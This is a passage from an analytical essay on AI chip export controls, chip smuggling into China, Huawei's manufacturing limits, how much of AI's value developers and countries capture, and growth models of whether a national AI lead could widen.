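Smuggling estimates have risen as new cases have come to light. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started with court cases and news investigations, then adjusted for undetected smuggling. The range is wide mostly because Epoch AI thought investigators might have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the total.

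The alleged smuggling methods are fairly simple. American prosecutors say one company bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. When an American official went to inspect them at a warehouse in Southeast Asia, he saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Customs records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

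Until recently the United States had only eight export-control officers overseas. Congress has funded more, and there should be 20 by the end of 2026. The new rule may increase smuggling, because some small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers could earn more by sending their chips to China than by looking for new customers.

Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI also reports that the amount sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each country's total has grown that fast, China now has roughly what the United States had two years ago. Yet on most tests, the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones.

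Part of the explanation is that a developer doesn't need most of a country's chips to train one strong model. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents alone would match what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Training on American models' answers also lets Chinese developers do more with fewer chips. A shortage does more to limit how many experiments a developer can run, how many companies can train large models at once, and how many customers they can serve.

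Chinese companies' experience fits this explanation. Several Chinese cloud providers have said that a lack of hardware is their biggest constraint in deploying large models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. That is weaker evidence, since a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm a company anywhere. Data centres show the difference in scale more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

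### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production. Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger than either figure, because its software is less mature and leaves more of each chip's computing power unused.

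Huawei has reduced the size of its logic dies, probably to get more working ones from SMIC. If flaws land at random on the silicon, the share of dies with no flaw is

**Yield = e^(−DA)**

where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the area of a die. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used dies of about 6.65 square centimetres, while those in its new Ascend 950 are about 4. Suppose there is one flaw in every 5 square centimetres. Then 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get 1.7 times as much usable silicon from each disc. The flaw rate here is only an illustration, but it shows why a factory with older machines would want to make smaller dies, even though each one does less.

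Memory limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's most capable chips. Half of Huawei's output will use a slower kind of memory, and about a third will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories could supply enough HBM for about 600,000 chips, assuming 70 percent of the packaged chips work. But its calculation starts from 7 million memory dies and seems to count each one as a finished stack, although a stack contains several dies. Epoch AI's lower figure is therefore more believable.

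Past production is a poor guide to what China can make alone. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

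### Do the controls help Chinese chip makers?

Supporters of the controls argue that they keep China short of computing power during the years when it matters most. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the United States should keep the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

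Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own industry and give Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Nvidia's official exports to China paused, and Huawei's chips now supply more of the country's AI computing power than Nvidia's do, at least on paper. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he is leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies in an effort to make the country over 70 percent self-sufficient across the whole chip industry by 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China's memory makers only one generation behind SK Hynix.

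Both arguments can be right because the United States restricts two different things. Restrictions on finished chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. For now Huawei cannot meet the demand, so extra customers add little to its output. Letting Nvidia sell H200s freely would take some of those customers from Huawei, but it would also give China far more computing power. The 3.4 million chips in the applications would have provided more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can currently use in total.

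China would have pursued self-sufficiency even without American controls. It restricted imports of the H20 chip after the United States had lifted its ban on exporting it, which suggests that Beijing was willing to accept a shortage to help its chip makers. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan describes an aggressive effort to localise nearly every part of chip production. The controls probably made this effort more urgent, but removing them would not end it.

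The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030, but Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic in its AI chips in 2030 to get around the limits of older machines. Forecasts of a rival's progress can also be badly wrong, as American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb were. If China developed a complete chip industry, the United States would lose its main way of limiting Chinese computing power, and Huawei could compete with Nvidia in other countries, much as Belgian machine makers came to compete with British ones.

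### Who earns the money from chips

Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, Fortune reported. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $385 billion. In recent years it has kept over 70 percent of its revenue after production costs, so an American company captures most of what customers pay for its chips. Much of the rest goes to suppliers such as TSMC and SK Hynix.

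Lost sales to China are part of the holding cost (c in the formula for the prize). China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s in roughly a year before the April 2025 ban. That is less than 5 percent of Nvidia's current annual revenue, but Chinese customers might have bought much more if they could. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the later applications would have brought Nvidia and AMD $85 billion.

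The true loss is smaller than that because Beijing might have blocked many of the purchases, and because Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere when supply is short. If TSMC cannot make enough for everyone, a chip that Nvidia does not sell to Alibaba may go to an American company at a similar price. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter while assuming no data-centre sales to China, according to HotHardware. The loss would grow if Nvidia had more chips than it could sell elsewhere.

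Other countries bear some of the controls' cost. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, and much of the region's capacity was meant for Chinese companies. The day after Washington announced the November rule, shares in two Malaysian companies that depend on data-centre construction fell nearly 20 percent each, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The controls may also force data-centre owners to cut their prices to attract American customers.

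The United States also cannot enforce the controls alone. It claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and in December 2024 it extended that authority with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Foreign suppliers have strong reasons to comply because they need American technology and customers. But they lose Chinese sales if they comply, and their governments do not always want controls as strict as Washington's. A bill before the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on supplying Chinese chip makers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

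China also has leverage because it controls many of the raw materials that chip makers need. It claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips behind the American lead. If there were a war or blockade there, the United States would lose its main source of new AI chips, and the Arizona factories could not quickly replace it. China would be hurt too. Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as the American one.

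## Who receives the money and the benefit from AI products

Innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. If AI developers kept a similar share, profits would be a poor reason for a country to fight over the lead in AI. But the estimate may not apply to advanced AI, because it is an average over mostly ordinary innovations, none of which could do most people's jobs.

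### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent

Suppose every firm makes a product for $100 until one finds a way to make it for $80. If it can charge just under $100, it keeps nearly all of the $20 saving. If competition holds its price to $81.40, it keeps 7 percent of the saving and its customers get the rest. Nordhaus writes α for the fraction that innovators keep in the first year. After that, the extra profit fades at a yearly rate λ, as patents expire, rivals imitate the product and better ones appear. If productivity grows steadily at a rate h, new innovations keep replacing some of the lost profit, and the extra profit margin settles at

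**μ = αh / (λ − h)**

In Nordhaus's model, if innovators initially capture 7 percent of the value of their innovations, that share decays by 20 percent a year, and productivity grows by 1 percent a year, the profit margin from innovation is 0.37 percent of costs. This margin includes only profit above the normal return for investment and risk, so a company that earns just a normal return on its research adds nothing to it.

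He could not observe the saving from every invention, so he inferred α from national statistics by comparing the profitability of American businesses outside farming with their productivity growth. If innovators had kept most of the gains, profit margins would have risen sharply whenever productivity grew quickly. They rose only slightly, and his eight estimates of α ranged from about 6 to 10 percent. He used 7 percent as his central figure for α and 20 percent for λ, which fits data on how long firms keep renewing their patents.

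To get from these figures to a share of the total gain, he assumed that the economy grows at 3 percent a year and discounted future profits at 10 percent. The total gain lasts forever and grows with the economy, while the innovator's part also fades. Nordhaus prints no formula for this step, but the following one fits his description, with r for the discount rate and g for growth:

**Share captured = α(r − g) / (r − g + λ)**

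His central figures give 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27, or 1.8 percent. Using the average of his eight estimates of α, 8.3 percent, gives the published 2.2 percent, so the difference may come from rounding. In either case, fading cuts the innovator's share to about a quarter of what it was in the first year.

The estimate is imprecise. An Econlib (2004) blogger suggested using a range instead, and Nordhaus does give one, from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. If profits fade at 40 percent a year instead of 20, his estimates of α rise to between 14 and 21 percent. He also tried to estimate the rate of fading from year-to-year changes in profits, but the results made no sense and he dropped them.

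The share of the gain that innovators keep also varies by industry. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction, while better weather forecasts benefit everyone who uses them. National price and productivity figures can also miss the value of new products. Some of the gains from American inventions go to foreigners, and Americans gain from foreign inventions, so Nordhaus could not tell which way trade distorts his result.

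Nordhaus's estimates are a useful warning about high expectations. He calculated that the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s would have made sense if the new internet and computer firms could keep most of the value they created. If they kept 7 percent, faster innovation would have added about $410 billion to their value instead of $5.8 trillion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) blamed the bubble on the mistake in its title. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to sell it at the old price, forgetting that plentiful gold would be cheap.

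By the earlier formula, the prize is worth 28 to an actor that captures 7 percent of the value and loses that share at 20 percent a year, compared with 2,000 to one that captures all of the value and keeps it permanently.

### When the inventor loses

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, David Teece explains why some inventors do much worse than others. His main example is EMI, a British electronics and record company that invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and another American firm, Technicare, already served hospitals and could copy the scanner's main features, and EMI lost its lead within six years. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield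 shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI.

Teece calls assets such as servicing, factories and sales networks "complementary" because an innovator needs them to make money from an invention. If others can easily copy the invention, profits tend to go to whoever owns the scarcest of these assets. An asset that anyone can hire, such as an ordinary delivery service, gives its owner little power. IBM's 1981 personal computer used standard parts and was not technically advanced, but IBM's reputation, a scarce asset, persuaded other companies to write software for it and shops to stock it. Makers of compatible machines later took much of the market.

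AI models are fairly easy to imitate, as the Chinese developers' short lag shows, so under Teece's theory the other things an AI company needs become important. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that secrecy or patents will keep rivals out for long, but they expect a few large companies to dominate because those companies control the computing power, the private data and the means of serving huge numbers of users. The economist Joshua Gans also expects there to be enough suppliers that models alone won't give a company much power.

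Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* puts more weight on customers. It compares AI developers to American railways, which carried goods for companies with a stronger hold on demand. One was Sears, a mail-order retailer whose sales grew from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. In this view, a business with loyal customers can buy AI from whichever supplier is cheapest.

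### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies' accounts suggest that computing power has been the scarcer asset so far. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before its initial public offering, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the main figures. OpenAI's accounts are harder to check. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, and the company's third-quarter result comes from an investor presentation described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

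| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (iXBT, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

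Revenue "run rates" are weaker evidence because a company calculates them by scaling up a short recent period to a full year, and auditors do not check them. In October OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes this as $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before, but according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, the $70 billion figure was OpenAI's projection for the end of the year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue works out at $40 billion a year.

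Much of the money goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing. In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, and that payment exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue. Cloud companies in turn spend heavily on Nvidia's chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, almost twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

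AI developers could still become very profitable. Anthropic's operating loss fell from 184 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 4 percent a year later, and it makes an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs. Investors expect much more. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is the present value of $150 billion a year forever. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion at an annual rate.

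The valuation is evidence of what investors believe, and their beliefs changed quickly. Prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, and some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later. Investors may be making the mistake Nordhaus described or may be right that AI is an exception.

### Falling prices and free users

Customers have benefited from a steep fall in the price of any fixed level of AI capability. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Stanford HAI calculated in 2025 that the lowest price for a model that matched GPT-3.5, a leading model of 2022, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens to $0.07 in the two years to October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices for a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

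Falling token prices have not always lowered customers' bills, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a task uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Customers also move to better models and use them for harder tasks. A customer's AI bill can therefore rise while last year's capability becomes almost worthless to its seller, since a developer can charge a high price only for what its rivals cannot yet do.

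Competition is already lowering prices. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic and has told investors that more cuts are possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) says that OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office work, 50 percent below two of its other models. Cheap open-weight models from China also push prices down.

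Most individual users pay nothing. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, so more than a billion others use it for free. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 and said in August that the ads were on course to earn $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per free user.

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning the value users receive beyond what they pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that four leading companies earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024.

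By that comparison, the companies received about 7 percent of the combined total. The match with Nordhaus's 7 percent is a coincidence, because he measured extra profit and this figure is revenue before costs. People may also misjudge how much money they would accept to give up a service. Giving up AI altogether is much worse than giving up one brand, so a user who values AI at $98 a month may refuse to pay $20 for ChatGPT when Google offers something similar free.

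Businesses that buy AI do not necessarily profit from it either. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), Anthropic said that more than half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for it over a year. These companies evidently expect to benefit, but in a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only 39 percent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5 percent.

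Knowledge at Wharton's *Generative AI Won't Create Value on Its Own* argues that adopters need complementary assets too, so some of these firms may be early in a long reorganisation. Others may never earn higher profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to halve the time an audit takes, competition will push down the price of audits and clients will get the saving, much as buyers of cloth did when British mills competed.

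### From a company to a country

A country captures more of the value from AI than its companies do, because many of the companies' customers live there. Suppose AI creates 100 units of value, American companies keep 10 as profit, and users receive the other 90 in proportion to their countries' share of world output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so American users would receive 22.5 units. That would bring the country's total to 32.5 and leave 67.5 for users abroad.

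A country's gain from dominance includes only what it would not get without leading, and users would get most of their 22.5 either way. If a Chinese company led and sold its products freely, American users would benefit from them as they do from other imports, and the United States would lose mainly the 10 in profit. It would lose more if China refused to sell, charged a monopoly price or threatened to cut off supplies in a dispute. A country that fears this has good reason to want a domestic supplier, which need not be the best in the world.

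Taxes increase what a government can spend but add little to the country's total gain. A tax on Anthropic's profits moves money from shareholders to the US treasury, and only the part that foreign shareholders pay adds to the United States' total gain. The tax revenue still matters for the preventive argument, because the government can spend it on weapons.

Military uses are the hardest to value. A model that finds flaws in a rival's computer systems may be worth far more to an army than its developer could charge for it, and Nordhaus's estimate does not cover such benefits. A government could forbid exports of such a model to keep the advantage for itself, but its companies would then lose foreign revenue, and foreign customers would have more reason to use Chinese open-weight models.

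A country's share also depends on where the complementary assets are. Teece points out that the American company RCA was primarily responsible for developing colour television, but American manufacturers did not earn most of the profits, because they could not compete at making the sets. He doubted that the United States could prosper by designing products that other countries made. Nvidia, which has TSMC make its chips, is a large exception because its designs and software are much harder to copy than a television.

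### If the owner stopped selling access

All of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI to others. A company whose AI could replace most workers might stop selling it and compete with its former customers. It could run its own law firms, software companies and laboratories, with far lower costs than any business that employed people. Workers receive roughly half of the world's income, so even a small part of their pay would be much more than any AI company has earned. If a company did this, the way innovators shared their gains in the past would be a poor guide to AI.

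Using the AI in-house would not necessarily earn the leader more than selling access to it. Suppose people can produce something for $100, the leader's AI can produce it for $20, and no other AI can do the work. The leader could enter the industry, charge just under $100 and keep nearly $80. It could also charge existing firms nearly $80 for access to the AI and leave them to deal with the customers. Either way, the leader can earn this much because it is the only supplier.

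A developer would earn more by keeping its AI to itself than by selling access if access were hard to price or protect. The developer may not know how much each customer gains, and so charge many of them too little. Customers may resell the AI's work or use its answers to train a rival model, as Chinese developers have done. Computing power may also be so scarce that the developer earns more by using it on a few very valuable projects than by renting it to millions of people.

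The owner would also need complementary assets. A drug designed by AI still needs trials, regulatory approval and doctors willing to prescribe it. Buying a hospital chain or a car maker takes money and time. Software and financial trading need fewer physical assets, so the owner would be more likely to start there. AI that could also build and run factories would remove some of these obstacles.

Teece notes that a government can obtain a share of the profits for its own firms by refusing a foreign innovator access to local assets or markets. An AI company taking over whole industries abroad would give many governments a reason to do this, and the company's own government might tax it heavily or break it up.

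Competition among suppliers would limit the profits even without government action. If a second developer offers AI that can do the same work for $30, anyone can buy access and enter the industry. The leader can then charge no more than about $30, and its profit falls from $80 to $10. In Nordhaus's terms, α drops from 100 percent to 12.5 percent. If the leader stops selling its AI, the second developer gains the leader's customers and more money to catch up.

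The second developer also needs enough computing power to serve customers. If it can handle only a tenth of the work, the only alternative to the leader for the rest is human labor at $100, so the leader can keep charging close to that. A short lag between models would therefore not guarantee competition if one company or country controlled most of the chips. To hold down prices across the economy, several suppliers would need both good models and the capacity to run them at scale.

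Some companies already use their AI in-house to develop better AI. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

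## Two growth models in which a lead widens or closes

An early lead in AI could grow if AI speeds up the work of building more AI, more chips and more factories. In the formula for the prize, d would then be negative. Nobody has seen this happen with AI, so the evidence comes from models. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, concluded in 2025 that the leading AI country could probably come to produce almost all of the world's output, but only if it worked hard to stop its techniques from spreading. In Tobias Sytsma's model, which RAND published in February 2026, the gap in income per person between two blocs reaches a hundredfold in about half of the simulations. Nearly all of those simulations assume that a lead in technology is self-reinforcing.

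### A larger economy that grows faster

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern because countries could then turn output into labour. A country that gets richer today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more people to work in them. With capable AI and robots, it could also build workers, whose output could be used to build more. Growth would therefore speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

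In the simplest version of his argument, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, which gives

**Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)**

Y0 is initial output, t is the number of years, and k sets how much the growth rate rises with output. Suppose k is 0.001 and two economies start with outputs of 30 and 20. At first, the larger economy grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller one at 2 percent.

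| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

The smaller economy always reaches a given size about 17 years after the larger one. At the start, this lead makes the larger economy only 50% larger. If both economies eventually doubled their output every two years, 17 years would be more than eight doublings, and the larger economy would be about 300 times the size of the smaller one. Likewise, a given lag between American and Chinese AI models is a larger gap when progress is faster.

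The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 33 years and four months, so it must stop being accurate before then. But Davidson's argument only requires output to double every couple of years, and he thinks AI and robots could eventually double in number within weeks.

The equation also assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output, but small countries have often grown quickly by trading with larger ones and using their inventions. Three of the four objections Davidson raises to his own argument come from links between countries.

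### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade freely grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull ahead after breaking off trade. With that share, it can also demand better terms by threatening to leave.

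Davidson thinks the United States' lead in AI could raise its share of world output above half. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, as he says Britain's did during the industrial revolution, the American share would go from 25 percent to a little over 70. But Maddison's estimates show only a threefold rise for Britain after 1700, which would take the United States to exactly 50 percent, where it would have no advantage.

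The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output, so Forethought treats a coalition as the more likely candidate. The United States produces about 25 percent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, for a total of 50.5 percent, which would fall below half without Australia.

Davidson's second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards and could then outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. If output were doubling every year or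 faster, he argues, the loss would soon look small.

This answer depends on the damage being equal. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses only half. Both sides then have the same output. An AI leader could easily lose more than others, because its advantage depends on chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

### AI at work in foreign factories

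Davidson is least certain about diffusion. Followers can copy techniques that a leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century.

Davidson expects a great deal of diffusion after AGI because American AI would need foreign factories. Even if American companies had AI that could do any office or laboratory work, they would still need machines, raw materials and, for a time, human manual labor to make robots, and most of these are outside the United States. In his example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use their existing machines to make better machines, and then robots. The robots then work in Germany and help build the next generation there.

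The US government could forbid sales of AI to foreign companies, but American developers might then lose those customers to Chinese competitors. A ban would also have to cover physical products, since a foreign engineer who buys one robot can take it apart.

If only one American company can supply the AI, it can keep most of the gain from the German robots. If several compete, the factory owners may keep most of it because their factories are scarcer than the AI. In either case, the German government can tax production within its borders.

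If Americans bought the German factories, the output would still count as German, but the profits would go to the United States. Forethought leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories and machines, and whether they could order their AI not to help foreigners copy American products.

### What it would take to exclude others

A country that wants the largest possible share of world output has to block sales that would make it richer. If an American company sells a robot to a Brazilian one, both gain. But other Brazilian companies may then learn how to make robots, which would reduce the future American share. The seller has no reason to count that loss, so the government would have to stop the sale. It would have to do the same for a vast number of other products, against the wishes of its own companies.

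Davidson therefore thinks outgrowing the world would take a large, coordinated effort. Many Americans would object to making their own country and friendly democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. He sees two more likely routes. A group that seized power inside the leading state could impose the necessary bans, or the United States and its allies could exclude authoritarian countries, as controls on advanced chips have already begun to do.

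There is a good case, however, that secrets would become easier to keep. Today many engineers know how a leading model works, and any of them can talk, change employers or spy. If AI systems took over the research, few people, if any, would know the important details. A foreign government can't plant a human spy among AI systems, and the owner may find it easier to prevent leaks from them than from a whole industry of people. A leader with better AI should also be harder to hack.

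Copying may be too slow as well. Suppose AI lets the leader do research at 100 times human pace. If the follower's human team needs two years to take apart a new machine and learn to make it, the leader will make 200 years' worth of progress in that time. If the follower's own AI makes the copying ten times faster, the job takes about ten weeks, and the leader still makes 20 years' worth of progress.

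The follower is in the most danger if its AI is much worse during those months. If its AI is nearly as good, whatever speeds up invention should also speed up copying, which is easier than inventing because the follower can learn from the product. The leader's software progress may also slow while countries are still building factories and robots, in which case a follower could get almost equally good AI in time to catch up.

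The argument about leaks also covers only some of the ways techniques spread. Chinese developers got more help from published results and products on sale than from spies, and a company that sells its AI will keep revealing something about it. Replacing researchers with AI also puts their skill into files that a thief could copy.

Secrecy would probably help most in a short, very fast race between countries with unequal AI. It would help much less over the years it takes to rebuild an economy, when the leader has to sell its products and work in other people's factories.

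### Would allies join?

Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who expect this may refuse to form the first bloc.

He gives four reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller group could use against the rest. AI might help them make promises they could not break. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the ideology and government reasons most convincing.

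The point about government doesn't apply to the coalition he thinks most likely, because no government rules the United States, Europe and Japan together. The United States already produces about half of the coalition's output, and a lead in AI would push it well past half. By helping to exclude China, its allies would make themselves the next group the United States could outgrow. They might still join if they feared China more than the United States, but they would have good reason to demand access to the AI and a share of the chips first.

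### Space, and a company on its own

Forethought also considers a country that takes resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country could collect the rest, and had enough raw materials to use it, its output might rise a billionfold. That is about 30 doublings, or 30 years of growth if output doubles every year.

A country with 60 percent of world output might collect 60 percent of the new energy from space, so expanding into space would not necessarily increase the leader's share. But it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader has 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. Once technology stops improving, the others can catch up by copying the leader's, unless the leader has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources.

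Davidson is unsure whether a country with a modest lead could take nearly everything. Its rivals would know what was at stake and might try to stop it before it was strong enough to ignore them. He leaves military intervention out of his analysis, so it does not establish whether a leader could finish outgrowing its rivals without being attacked.

A single company would find this harder. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories, machines and buildings than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion and expected to lose its monopoly in nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson initially estimated that capital would double in about a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because AI might improve a great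 deal before the company had to start building. He still thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, partly because its own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### Sytsma's three gaps

In Davidson's equation, an actor grows faster because it is larger. Sytsma instead models how a leader might turn better technology into wider use, more income and more hardware, and whether the follower can catch up in the meantime. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage if these effects keep widening the income gap and the follower can do nothing in time to restore the balance. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this does not mean that the leader can force others to obey it.

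The RAND model has three main gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, is in how much good AI raises productivity. The deployment gap, z, is in how widely each bloc uses it. The hardware gap, h, is in the chips, data centres and power available to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. These equations give the yearly change in each gap:

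**dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)**

**dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)**

**dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h**

If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the leader's income per person relative to a follower's equals its relative technology multiplied by its relative deployment. A leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment therefore has four times the income per person.

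| Term | What it represents | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if followers copy, positive if better AI helps the leader make still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz, λh | How fast followers close the deployment and hardware gaps | −0.36 to −0.09 and −0.37 to −0.10 |
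| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

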